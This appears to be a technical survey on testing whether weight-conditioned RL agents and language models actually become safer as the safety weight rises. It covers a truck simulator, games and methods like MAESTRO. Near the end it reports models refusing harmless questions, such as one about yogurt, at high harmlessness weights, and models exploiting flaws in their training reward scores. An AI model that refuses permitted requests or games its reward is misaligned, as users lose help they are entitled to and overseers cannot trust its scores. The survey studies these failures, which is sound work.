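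Discounting can also let the safety return improve while the number of accidents rises. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision that happens 100 steps later counts for 37% as much. An agent that replaced one early collision with two 100 steps later would improve its safety return but crash twice instead of once.

A higher safety weight can raise average safety while lowering safety in some situations. Suppose half of all trips are on icy roads and the truck cannot detect ice. One policy has a safety return of 6 on every trip, while another gets 10 on dry roads and 4 on ice, for an average of 7. A higher safety weight may switch the truck to the second policy, which is less safe on ice. If the truck could detect ice and acted optimally in each condition, the theorem would apply to dry and icy trips separately. It would still not apply to each moment of a trip, because a safer trip may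 include a riskier step, such as a lane change to get away from an erratic driver.

Finally, the safety reward may not match what people mean by safety. If C's measured safety return is 9 but its true safety is 5, perhaps because its sensors miss some collisions, moving from B to C lowers true safety from 6 to 5. When the measured return is within m of the truth for every available policy, true safety can fall by at most 2m along an admissible path. That limit is hard to establish, because raising the safety weight favors policies with high measured safety, including those that score high only because of measurement errors. Rewards learned from human judgments can be even less accurate, since the learning method may swap two objectives.

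## Testing whether safety rises with its weight in trained agents

The theorem in the previous section covers only optimal policies, so a tester has to measure whether a trained network's safety return rises with the safety weight. De las Heras Molins and colleagues studied this question using three games with three objectives each.

### Three games and two agents that ignore the weights

In Tetris, the agent earns rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid. They earn rewards for eating food and the remains of dead snakes, and are penalized for dying. The third game is a MOBA (multiplayer online battle arena), in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players earn rewards for gaining experience and destroying enemy towers, and are penalized for dying. The death penalties in Snake and the MOBA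 are the study's closest equivalent to a safety objective.

The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first received the weighting as an input. The second trained under the same random weightings but never saw them. The third was plain PPO, trained on a single total reward, which left out the death penalty in the MOBA. The researchers trained each kind of agent 30 times per game and kept the best, judged by success in the game and by return at equal weights. They tested these agents at 30 equally spaced weightings, with 2,048 episodes per weighting in Tetris, 128 in the MOBA and 4 in Snake.

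| Game | Hypervolume, plain PPO | Hypervolume, weights hidden | Hypervolume, weights given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.330 | 0.345 | 0.365 |
| Snake | 1.168 | 0.310 | 1.021 |
| Tetris | 0.127 | 0.118 | 0.428 |

Plain PPO, which users cannot steer, has the highest hypervolume in two of the three games. The researchers rescaled every return to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 below, so the highest possible hypervolume is 1.1³, or 1.331. Plain PPO's 1.330 in the MOBA means it was almost the best agent on all three objectives at once, so even a user with strong preferences would have done better with it than with the steerable agent.

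Sparsity was the only standard metric that clearly separated the steerable agent from the other two in every game. The steerable agent scored worst on it because its outcomes were the most spread out.

To measure control, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return:

| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | clearing lines | 0.87 |
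| Tetris | dropping pieces | 0.73 |
| Tetris | rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| MOBA | experience | 0.74 |
| MOBA | not dying | 0.52 |
| MOBA | enemy towers | 0.06 |
| Snake | not dying | 0.96 |
| Snake | food | −0.16 |
| Snake | remains of dead snakes | −0.66 |

The Tetris agent responds to all three weights. The MOBA agent's success against towers has almost no relation to the weight on towers, and the Snake agent eats fewer remains when the user asks for more. The three Snake values average 0.05, so reporting only the average would make this agent seem to ignore its weights, when it actually responds strongly to two of them, one in the wrong direction.

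De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the inverted objective may point to a problem in the reward design. The sizes of the rewards support this. The agent receives 0.01 for eating remains, 0.1 for eating food and −1 for dying. Moving weight onto remains takes away most of the agent's reason to stay alive, and the snake can't eat remains after it dies. That would explain the result, though the study did not test it.

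Even an optimal policy could score below 1 here, because the 30 weightings do not lie on an admissible path, but it should not score far below 0. When weightings are spread evenly over the triangle, high and low weights on remains are paired with about the same mix of ratios between the other two weights. The correlation then roughly averages over many admissible paths, and an optimal policy never gets worse along any of them. However, all 256 snakes play with the same weighting, so changing it also changes each snake's opponents, which the theorem assumes stay fixed. The fault may therefore lie partly in the game and not only in the training.

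### What rank correlation misses

The study used Spearman's rank correlation. For each objective, the tester ranks the weightings by the objective's weight, ranks them again by its return, and calculates

ρ = cov(rank of weight, rank of return) / (σ of weight ranks × σ of return ranks)

A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Tied results each receive the average of the ranks they span. Jiang and colleagues base their ordering score on the same statistic.

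Here is the calculation for the four-policy example on 11 weightings, taking D at the tie at 0.8:

| Safety weight | Safety, optimal policy | Rank | Safety, faulty policy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6, 0.7 | 9 | 7.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

The optimal policy scores 0.97. The faulty policy, which fails the user who wants only safety, still scores 0.72. The Tetris agent scored about the same as the faulty policy for dropping and rotating pieces.

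The score also doesn't measure the size of a drop. If the safety return at w = 1 were 5.9 instead of 2, the ranks would be the same, so the score would still be 0.72. A policy that followed A at w = 0 and D everywhere else would never lose safety return as the weight rose, but it would score only 0.50 because most of its results are tied.

Counting pairs has similar problems. Huang and colleagues raise one weight in 15 steps, keep the others in fixed proportion, and report the share of the 105 pairs in which the higher weight gave the higher return. Ties count as failures, so even with exact returns, the optimal policy in the four-policy example would score only 0.79 on their steps, compared with 0.71 for the faulty one. In one of their simulators, the four training methods averaged between 0.79 and 0.85, so a reader cannot tell from those averages whether the policies contained real inversions.

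Comparing only the two ends of the range is an even weaker test. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car with adjustable weights on speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. They plotted behavior at several levels of each weight, with 20 episodes per level and the remaining weights drawn at random, but tested statistical significance only between weights of 0 and 1. The faulty policy would pass such a test because its safety return is 0 at one end and 2 at the other. The test would miss the failure between them, where safety climbs to 10 and then collapses.

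### A test for inversions

A stricter test looks for the worst broken promise instead of the general trend. Let S(w) be the safety return at safety weight w on one admissible path. The quantity to report is the deepest inversion:

deepest inversion = the largest value of S(w) − S(w′) over all pairs with w < w′

It is 8 for the faulty policy and 0 for the optimal one, in the units of the safety return. The test goes as follows:

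1. Choose a path by fixing the proportions of the other weights, and choose K safety weights along it.
2. Draw n random seeds, each of which fixes the chance events of one episode, such as the traffic. Run the network at all K weights on every seed.
3. For every pair of weights, calculate the average drop in safety across seeds and divide it by its standard error.
4. Work out how large the biggest of these ratios would be by luck alone, and count only the drops that exceed that threshold.
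5. Report the deepest confirmed inversion, the two weights where it occurs and its margin of error.

With more than two objectives, the tester repeats this on several paths, because a policy may behave well when speed and energy have equal weight but not when one has much more weight than the other.

When return estimates are noisy, safety needs to be compared across all pairs of weights, not only neighbors. With exact returns, checking neighbors is enough, because any inversion implies a drop between some two neighboring weights. But if noisy estimates show safety falling by 0.5 at each of ten steps, no single step may stand out, while the total fall of 5 will. Inversions between distant weights also matter more, because a nearly optimal policy can have deep inversions only between weights that are close together.

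Testing every weight on the same seeds reduces noise when results on the same seed are correlated, as it does for estimates of utility loss. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared government policies with and without a basic income in an economic simulator and found correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. If the two variances are similar, r runs on shared seeds give about as much precision as r/(1 − ρ) independent runs, where ρ is here the correlation between paired results. Even at a correlation of 0.68, each run is equivalent to about three independent ones. In one comparison, the interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with shared seeds, while the independent analysis gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

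A truck that drives differently soon meets different traffic, which weakens the correlation between runs that share a seed. A tester should measure this correlation in a small trial first, because sharing seeds would make the comparison less precise if the correlation is negative.

**A threshold for the biggest drop.** Suppose a policy has the same safety return at 11 weights, and the tester runs 50 independent episodes at each. The highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.45 standard deviations on average. Half the time, the highest estimate will be at a lower safety weight than the lowest estimate, so safety will appear to fall as its weight rises even though it is constant.

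The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Eleven weights make 55 pairs, so the permitted error rate for each pair falls from 5% to 0.09%, and the threshold rises from 1.64 to 3.12 standard errors. Zhao and Kaplan (2025), in *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity*, instead estimate the distribution of the largest ratio. They resample the data many times, recenter it so that only chance variation remains, and take the value that the largest ratio exceeds in 5% of the samples. For the truck, this means resampling whole seeds to keep each seed's results at all 11 weights together. Zhao and Kaplan compare only neighboring points, but the same resampling works for all pairs. For independent episodes, it would lower the threshold only slightly, to about 3.0. The gain can be larger when the comparisons overlap more.

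Chetverikov (2012), in *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models*, offers another way to gain statistical power. His test pools nearby points using many different weighting schemes and keeps the scheme that shows the clearest drop. It also sets aside stretches where the function is plainly rising, which lowers the threshold for detecting a drop elsewhere. A tester could use it to spread episodes over hundreds of safety weights rather than 11. However, the theory assumes a smooth function, and a preference-conditioned policy may change abruptly between nearby weights.

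None of these corrections helps find an inversion between the tested weights. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) addresses the same problem for ordinary prediction models. Its method fits a simpler, transparent model to the one under test and uses a logic solver to check the simpler model for violations. A tester could fit such a model to the measured safety returns, then run the real policy at the pairs of weights where the solver finds a violation. Any inversion found this way needs to be confirmed with fresh seeds before the tester reports it.

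### How many episodes the test needs

The number of episodes depends on the size of the drop compared with the spread of single-episode returns. To detect a drop of δ standard deviations between two weights with independent episodes, each weight needs

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where z₁ is the threshold and z₂ sets the chance of catching a real drop. For a one-sided error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, these are 1.645 and 0.842. A drop of half a standard deviation then takes about 50 episodes per weight. The table includes the Bonferroni correction for 11 weights.

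| Drop, in standard deviations | One pair chosen in advance | 10 neighboring pairs | All 55 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 94 | 126 |
| 0.25 | 198 | 374 | 502 |

Searching all 55 pairs thus requires about two and a half times as many episodes per level as testing one. If results on shared seeds have a correlation of 0.5, all of these episode counts halve. Surmann and colleagues' 20 episodes per level would be enough to detect a drop of about 0.8 standard deviations in a single pair.

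Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give guidelines for comparing two training algorithms. They warn that a statistical test's error rates become inaccurate when the data break its assumptions. Safety data often break them because most episodes contain no accident. If the collision rate rises from 1% to 2%, the drop in safety is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and detecting it takes about 1,820 episodes per weight.

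A test that finds no inversion proves little unless it was large enough to detect one. Zhao and Kaplan illustrate this with the incomes of 29,501 people at seven levels of education. They found no significant fall in income at any of the six steps between levels. When they tested for evidence of a rise instead, they found it at only three steps. The other three were inconclusive, including one where the estimate fell slightly.

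The reversed question is too demanding for a safety weight, because even under a perfect policy safety stays flat over much of the range. A tester can instead put an upper limit on the size of any drop. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier retesting example, and the tester uses 400 shared seeds with a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of each difference is 0.13. With a threshold of 3, if none of the 55 estimates shows a drop, the tester can say with about 95% confidence that safety falls by no more than 0.4 between any two tested weights. Without shared seeds, the limit would be 0.85.

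### Flat lines and real inversions

Earlier sections described three harmless patterns that can look like a failure to respond: a plateau where one policy stays best, a tie between two policies, and a fall in safety along a path that is not admissible. A flat line is also harmless when the objectives do not conflict. For example, if the fastest policy is also the safest, the safety return should stay at its highest value.

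A flat line can also mean that training failed, as it does for the policy that always follows C. To tell the cases apart, the tester can compare the line's level with the best safety return of any other policy, such as one trained on safety alone.

One of Huang and colleagues' results shows why the comparison is worth making. With one training method, raising the weight on smooth movement had practically no effect, and only 53% of pairs were in the right order, which is about chance. The same method got at least 94% of pairs right for arm swing, foot clearance and step width. Another method, on the same robot, made smoothness respond about 18 times as strongly and got 89% of pairs right. A response was therefore possible, at least in principle, but the first policy did not learn it. This is a fault but not an inversion, because raising the weight did not make movement rougher.

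The MOBA tower results are harder to judge. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that some objectives level off once their weight passes a certain point, and they suggest that weak correlations may come from the reward, the training or the structure of the game. A winning team destroys towers however its members weight the objectives, so the objectives may hardly conflict. But plain PPO was close to the best on all three, so the steerable agent had a good deal of room to improve.

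An inversion is real if it appears on an admissible path, remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons and recurs with new seeds. As the previous section showed, a deep inversion between two close weights may reduce users' utility only slightly, but it would still surprise someone who turned the safety control up slightly.

### A truck tested at 500 weightings

Pathare and colleagues, whose truck example opened the first section, used an explicit safety objective and tested far more weightings than most studies. Under this objective, the truck gains 4.41 euros for arriving and loses 1,000 euros for a collision, so one collision cancels the revenue from about 227 trips. The reward for running out of time is zero.

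They ran the 500 weightings, with five episodes each, on an empty road, in medium traffic and in heavy traffic. This table counts the collision-free outcomes that no other collision-free outcome beat on the trade-offs they charted:

| Traffic | Outcomes kept | Always arrived | Never arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| Medium | 22 | 11 | 1 |
| Heavy | 17 | 5 | 3 |

The trucks that always arrived show a clear trade-off between time and energy. On the empty road, raising the average speed from 19 to 23 meters per second cut the driver's pay from 2.20 to 1.80 euros but raised the energy cost from 1.63 to 2.35 euros. The cheapest trips cost about 0.0012 euros per meter in all three settings, which matches a calculated optimum for constant speed.

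The trucks that never arrived averaged between 1.4 and 2.1 meters per second, roughly walking pace. They saved energy and had no collisions in their five episodes, so they stayed in the results. The safety reward counts only collisions and arrivals, although few people would call a 44-ton truck moving that slowly on a highway safe.

Five episodes per weighting are very few for a claim about collisions. A truck that crashes in 10% of episodes has a 59% chance of finishing five without a crash. If it crashed at that rate at every weighting, about 295 of the 500 weightings would still show no collisions. Five clean episodes at a single weighting rule out only collision rates above 45%, at 95% confidence.

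The study also reports two averages over 50 weightings, best-in-set utility and as-executed utility. At the end of training, these were 0.34 and −0.30 for the new method, and −0.16 and −22.7 for the older baseline. A trip without a crash costs a few euros, so the loss of 22.7 almost certainly comes from collisions, which the best-in-set figure of −0.16 does not reflect. The new method's gap between the two averages is small enough that trucks running out of time could explain it.

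The table compares the study's test with the three others in this section.

| Study | Other weights | Weightings tested | Result reported for each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| De las Heras Molins and colleagues | spread over the triangle | 30 | rank correlation |
| Huang and colleagues | in fixed proportion | 15 per objective | share of pairs in order, average slope |
| Surmann and colleagues | random | several levels per objective | trend, and a test of weight 0 against 1 |
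| Pathare and colleagues | spread over the triangle | 500 | costs and arrival rates, collision-free outcomes only |

Only Huang and colleagues followed admissible paths, and none of the four reported the deepest inversion. Surmann and colleagues kept collisions in a fixed part of the reward that users cannot adjust, so the useful check is whether their car's collisions stay rare as the weight on aggressiveness rises. Pathare and colleagues let users adjust the safety weight but never plotted the safety return or the collision rate against it, so their results don't show whether giving safety more weight makes the truck crash less. The filter on lane changes may also prevent so many collisions that raising the weight has little further effect, which would be a harmless plateau.

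The existing episodes would have been enough for a rough check. In each traffic setting, 500 weightings with five episodes each give 2,500 trips. Comparing the half with more weight on safety to the half with less would be enough to detect a rise in collisions from 1% to about 2.3%. If the 2,500 trips were instead spread along a single path of 11 weightings, each weighting would get 227, enough to detect a rise from 1% to about 5% between two weightings chosen in advance.

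To detect a doubling from 1% to 2% between two chosen weightings, a test covering all 11 would need about 20,000 trips, or about three million simulated steps. That is three times as many steps as the researchers used to train the truck in each setting.

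## Language models that accept objective weightings

Some language models also take a weighting as input, so users can ask for more helpful or more cautious answers. The objectives are usually helpfulness and harmlessness, and an episode is one response to one prompt. Reward models, separate networks trained on human judgments, score each response on each objective. The return vector J(w) contains the average score for each objective over a set of prompts.

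### How the weighting reaches the model

Some models read the weighting as text in the prompt. Lee and colleagues' training method, MAESTRO, puts a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a short description of each objective before the user's question. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead writes each weight after a special marker for its objective. Nothing in the design of either model makes 79% and 80% produce similar behavior. Either model may also react unpredictably to a form it never saw in training, such as "0.8" or "mostly harmless".

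Engineers can avoid this by having the software write the sentence from a slider setting. If the slider allows only whole percentages, there are 101 possible sentences for two objectives and 5,151 for three, so a tester could try them all, but there are about 4.6 million for five.

The rest of the prompt also affects how well the weighting works. Lee and colleagues suggest that a long question can weaken the weighting's influence on the response. Leaving out the descriptions of the objectives reduced the model's coverage of extreme trade-offs. A user could also type a second, contradictory weighting into the question, or name objectives that the model was never trained on. When Lee and colleagues changed only the sentence stating the weighting, a model trained to balance harmlessness against helpfulness could also trade humor against helpfulness. Its responses covered four to five times the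 range that the same prompts produced in the model before this training. A tester therefore has to know which objectives users will be able to name.

Rewarded Soups trains one specialist model per objective, then merges them by averaging their parameters (the numbers that define each network) in proportion to the weights. Training optimizes only the points where one objective has all the weight. Every other weighting produces a blend that was never trained, so the middle of the range needs the most testing. Bone Soups, a variant, trains its specialists on lopsided mixtures of the objectives. Lee and colleagues found that its range of trade-offs collapsed at the degree of lopsidedness its inventors suggested as optimal.

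**Mixing next-token probabilities.** A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Multi-objective decoding runs every specialist at each step and combines their probabilities. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, give the rule, which for two specialists is

p(token) ∝ p₁(token)^w₁ × p₂(token)^w₂

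Suppose the helpful specialist assigns equal probability to a dangerous token and a safe one, while the harmless specialist makes the dangerous one a billion times less likely. If these are the only two candidates, the dangerous token's probability is about 1 in 30,000 at equal weights, 11% at a harmlessness weight of 0.1, and 50% at zero. Nearly all the change happens below a weight of 0.2, where a grid with steps of 0.1 has only two points. The rule also approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, so it can reproduce the inversion described in "When a higher safety weight must give more safety".

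**Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, train one adapter per objective and add them to each adapted layer in proportion to the weights:

layer(w) = original layer + s × (w₁ × adapter₁ + w₂ × adapter₂)

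where s is a fixed scale. The adapters train together under changing weightings, unlike merged specialists. Other designs put the weights elsewhere in the network. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conditional language policies, which feed them into the attention layers, and Panacea, which uses them as scaling factors inside its adapters. With all of these designs there is no wording to get wrong, but the software has to reject negative weights and weights that do not sum to one, because the formula accepts any numbers.

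A tester can use the training schedule to decide which weightings to check. Karouzos and Aletras cycle through four weightings: the two corners, equal weights and one random draw. Training starts at equal weights and moves toward the corners. According to their formula, the larger weight in each corner weighting passes 0.97 after about 30 of the 500 updates. After that, only the random draw trains the weightings between the middle and a corner, and it always stays on the same side of the middle, so the other side gets almost no further training.

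It is unclear which route gives the most control. In a 9-billion-parameter model, Karouzos and Aletras moved the average helpfulness score by 1.93 with adapters and by 0.30 with text in the prompt. But Lee and colleagues got better results from text than from Panacea. The training method probably matters at least as much as the route. When Karouzos and Aletras varied only the adapter mixture during training, or only the weights on the rewards, both scores moved by less than 0.2.

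### Training against the worst-served weightings

Most methods maximize the average scalarized return over a fixed distribution of weightings. Lee and colleagues prove a short lemma about what this can do to a small, difficult region. Suppose policy X earns Δ less than policy Y in that region, which contains a share ε of the weightings, and Δ more everywhere else. Then

average for X − average for Y = (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ

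X has the higher average whenever the region holds less than half of the weightings, even though its lowest return is Δ lower. If the gains and losses differ in size, a small gain elsewhere can offset a larger loss in the region. When the region holds a tenth of the weightings, each unit gained elsewhere offsets a loss of up to nine units there.

For example, suppose engineers could repair the faulty policy above w = 0.9 only by making all other users 0.9 units worse off. The repair would raise the lowest scalarized return from 1.9 to about 6 but lower average utility from 7.24 to 7.18, so training to maximize the average would keep the fault.

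The lemma shows that such a choice is possible, not that it is common. If a single network could act optimally at every weighting, nobody would have to accept worse performance. Lee and colleagues note that the network would then be optimal under any fixed distribution.

MAESTRO replaces the fixed distribution with an adversary, the adaptive Dirichlet distribution described in "Searching the weight range for failures". A full round works like this:

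1. Draw eight prompts, and a weighting for each from the current distribution.
2. Generate a response to each prompt, convert each reward to a smoothed rank within the batch, and combine the ranks using the weights to get a score R.
3. For each objective, calculate gᵢ, the average over the batch of (R − average R) × (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ).
4. Multiply the objective's Dirichlet parameter αᵢ by exp(−η gᵢ), with step size η, and keep the result between 0.001 and 100.
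5. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution and train the model on them with PPO, using the actual rewards instead of the ranks.

Suppose a response at a harmlessness weight of 0.9 scores 0.3 below the batch average in the first round, when both parameters are 1. The expected log weight is then −1 for both objectives. With η = 0.1, this response alone raises the harmlessness parameter from 1 to about 1.003 and lowers the helpfulness parameter to about 0.995, so later rounds will draw slightly more weightings that favor harmlessness.

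Lee and colleagues call the update a heuristic because each rank depends on the other responses in the batch. They prove that limiting the parameters to 100 makes little difference. With two objectives, some permitted distribution has an average return within about 0.14 × L of the lowest return at any single weighting, where L is the fastest rate at which the return changes with the weighting. But they do not prove that the update finds that distribution.

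In practice the adversary mostly chose weightings from the middle of the range, where returns were much lower than at the corners. Low returns there may reflect only the need to compromise between objectives (see "Choosing what counts as the worst case"), so a model could perform badly for users who want only harmlessness and still get little extra training on their weighting.

### Results at eleven weightings

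Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, and tested it with harmlessness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They averaged the results over five seeds. Rewards-in-Context, a competing method, puts target reward values in the prompt instead of weights.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average utility | Lowest scalarized return | Gap between best and worst |
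|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 |

MAESTRO's lowest return is 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competitor, Bone Soups. At the weighting where Bone Soups did worst, MAESTRO returned at least 0.76, so Bone Soups's utility loss there was at least 0.35. MAESTRO's loss is harder to judge because Lee and colleagues leave the natural reference, a separate model for each weighting, out of their tables. They do plot these models and find that MAESTRO matches or beats them. The separate models took 102 hours of computing time on one graphics processor, compared with 9 for MAESTRO.

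Rewarded Soups clearly outperforms Panacea on hypervolume and average utility. Its return at its worst weighting is 0.02 lower, but that difference is smaller than the standard deviation of Panacea's result (0.07), so the two are effectively tied on that measure.

A small gap in the last column can mislead, because it may mean that the model ignores its weights. In the four-policy example, a policy that always follows B has a gap of 2 (scores from 6 to 8), while the optimal policy has a gap of 3.14 (scores from 6.86 to 10). Lee and colleagues give the same warning and advise reading the gap together with the lowest return.

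The metrics disagree more on a second task, summarizing Reddit posts, where the objectives were the quality of the summary and its faithfulness to the post:

| Method | Hypervolume | Average utility | Lowest scalarized return | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 2.15 |
| Bone Soups | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 2.26 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 1.32 |
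| Rewarded Soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.96 |
| Panacea | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.62 | 3.14 |

A different method ranks first on each metric. Panacea has the highest average utility but the lowest return of the five methods at its worst weighting. MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume, though its lead is much smaller than the variation between its own runs, and it ranks fourth on return at the worst weighting.

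One reason is that these two objectives barely conflict. The rank correlation between their scores was −0.19, compared with −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness, so there was little trade-off for any method to learn. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO wrote nearly the same summaries at every weighting. Separately trained models also hardly differed, so MAESTRO's lack of variation was probably harmless.

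MO-ODPO, a 2025 method that also writes the weighting into the prompt, samples two responses and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted total. If one response is better on both objectives, it has the higher total at every weighting, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on Llama-2-7B, it failed to steer the model, which behaved almost the same at every weighting, even on harmlessness and helpfulness, where other methods produced a wide range of behavior. The original study, which used a larger model and trained all of its parameters, did report a range of trade-offs.

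The choice of training weightings also affected how well these methods worked. MO-ODPO worked best with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. Lee and colleagues also cite the original study of conditional language policies, in which a version that read the weights from the prompt was easier to steer when trained on a narrower distribution of weightings. Better control over part of the range may therefore require training on less of the range.

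MAESTRO's results come from a small, old base model and from reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness built on the even older GPT-2, with responses cut off after 128 tokens. The results cover only eleven weightings, so they don't show what happens at others, such as 85%. The tables also don't give the harmlessness score at each weighting, so they can't show whether a safety floor holds or whether harmlessness rises with its weight.

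### Decoding for the worst weighting

Son and colleagues protect against bad weightings by not asking the user for one. Their method, robust multi-objective decoding, builds a response in blocks of tokens:

1. The original model proposes 16 possible next blocks.
2. For each block, a trained network estimates the final reward on every objective.
3. The method calculates the weighting under which even the best choice among these blocks would do worst, allowing for a penalty on moving away from the original model.
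4. It keeps the block with the highest estimated total under that weighting and moves on to the next one.

Apart from the penalty, this is the same as maximizing the lowest reward. In the four-policy example, the method would follow B five times out of seven and C otherwise, which returns 6.86 on both speed and safety. This is also the lowest value of V(w). A verifier would have only one policy to test, and that policy would meet a safety floor of 5 on average. But a user who wants only speed or only safety would lose 3.14. The result also depends on the units, because the method directly compares rewards on different objectives.

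Robust decoding had a modest measured benefit over fixed equal weights. GPT-4o judged each response against the original model's by comparing the lower of each one's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Robust decoding won 59.1% of comparisons and equal weights won 57.6%. With about a thousand prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The clearest safety benefit came on a dataset with five objectives, where robust decoding improved safety but equal weights traded it for gains on the other four.

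### Scoring safety with a measure the model never trained on

All of these scores come from reward models, and training teaches a language model to produce whatever its reward models score highly. Lee and colleagues therefore rescored the same responses with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context performed much worse on both datasets they tried, probably because it learns to reproduce specific scores from the reward models used in its training.

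On the second dataset, HH-RLHF, the new scores showed a fault in every method. At high harmlessness weights, the models refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals high for harmlessness, but the new one scored them low. By the new scores, responses therefore got worse on both objectives as the harmlessness weight approached 1. This is an inversion, and a test that used only the training scores would have missed it.

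The new reward model may be wrong, however. Its low score for refusing to discuss yogurt may reflect helpfulness as much as safety, since the refusal is unhelpful but hardly harmful. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison, because refusing is usually the correct response to its questions. A tester checking a safety floor would do better to count harmful answers directly, using people or a separate safety classifier, and to count refusals of harmless questions separately.

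The independent measure matters most at high safety weights, where the model is most likely to exploit flaws in the training score.

### Harmful prompts at low harmlessness weights

Karouzos and Aletras ran one of the few tests that use harmful prompts across a single model's whole range of weightings. They gave each model 1,354 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset at 11 weightings, including a harmlessness weight of zero, and generated one response per prompt. They also counted reversals, where an objective's average score falls between neighboring weightings even though its weight rises.

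On the 9-billion-parameter model, adapters produced no reversals in harmlessness and one in helpfulness. Text in the prompt produced two in harmlessness and three in helpfulness, the fewest among the competing methods that take a weighting. The count is only a rough guide to inversions because it includes falls as small as a millionth of a point and does not measure how large each fall is.

With no reversals, the average harmlessness score must be lowest at a weight of zero, where it was 1.98 points lower than at a weight of one. The highest average was at least 8.62, so the average at zero was at least 6.64. Some responses could still have failed seriously, because a fall of 1.98 in the average could mean that every response got slightly worse or that a tenth of them got worse by about 20 points.

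One published example shows how a single prompt can depart from the average. The prompt asks for manipulation techniques used in marketing:

| Harmlessness weight | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | declines and offers ethical strategies | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | explains false scarcity, with a warning | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 0 | explains misleading "original" prices, with a caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 |

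Raising the harmlessness weight from 0 to 0.5 lowered the harmlessness score by 2 points on this prompt, although the average over all prompts never fell.

A rate of harmful answers is easier to interpret than an average score. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, report such rates for models trained separately on each objective:

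| Training | Harmless responses | Win rate on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |

These models show what can happen at a corner, although they do not accept weightings themselves. Under Rewarded Soups, a user who sets the harmlessness weight to zero gets the helpfulness specialist unchanged. If that specialist resembled the one in the table, 70% of its answers to harmful prompts would be unsafe. A tester needs many prompts to support a strict limit on harmful answers at that corner. If none of 1,354 answers were harmful, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the rate on similar prompts is below about 0.2%.

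Some training methods may make low weights riskier than they appear. A method by He and colleagues penalizes the model when its rewards differ too much from the weights themselves. With a harmlessness weight of zero, the target for the harmlessness reward is also zero. If the reward is well above that, training pushes it down rather than ignoring it.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RACO, that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, at a weighting the user chooses. When the objectives conflict, RACO adds a correction to improve the one that is falling behind. The correction has its own weights, each capped at the user's weight for that objective.

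For example, a user might give harmlessness a weight of 0.1 when the correction would give harmlessness 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2. The cap reduces the 0.8 to 0.1, but the method then rescales the correction, so harmlessness still makes up a third of it. If the user gives harmlessness zero weight, the correction does too. RACO's convergence proof applies to one weighting at a time and guarantees only convergence to a point where small changes no longer improve the weighted loss. It doesn't limit utility loss or the rate of harmful answers.

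Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before release and restricting them where necessary. Software can easily enforce a minimum harmlessness weight when it controls adapters, merged models or token probabilities, but this is harder when the weighting is text, because users can write their own instructions. Engineers can also limit harm directly during training. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, trains language models to maximize one objective while keeping the others, which can include harmlessness, above adjustable thresholds.
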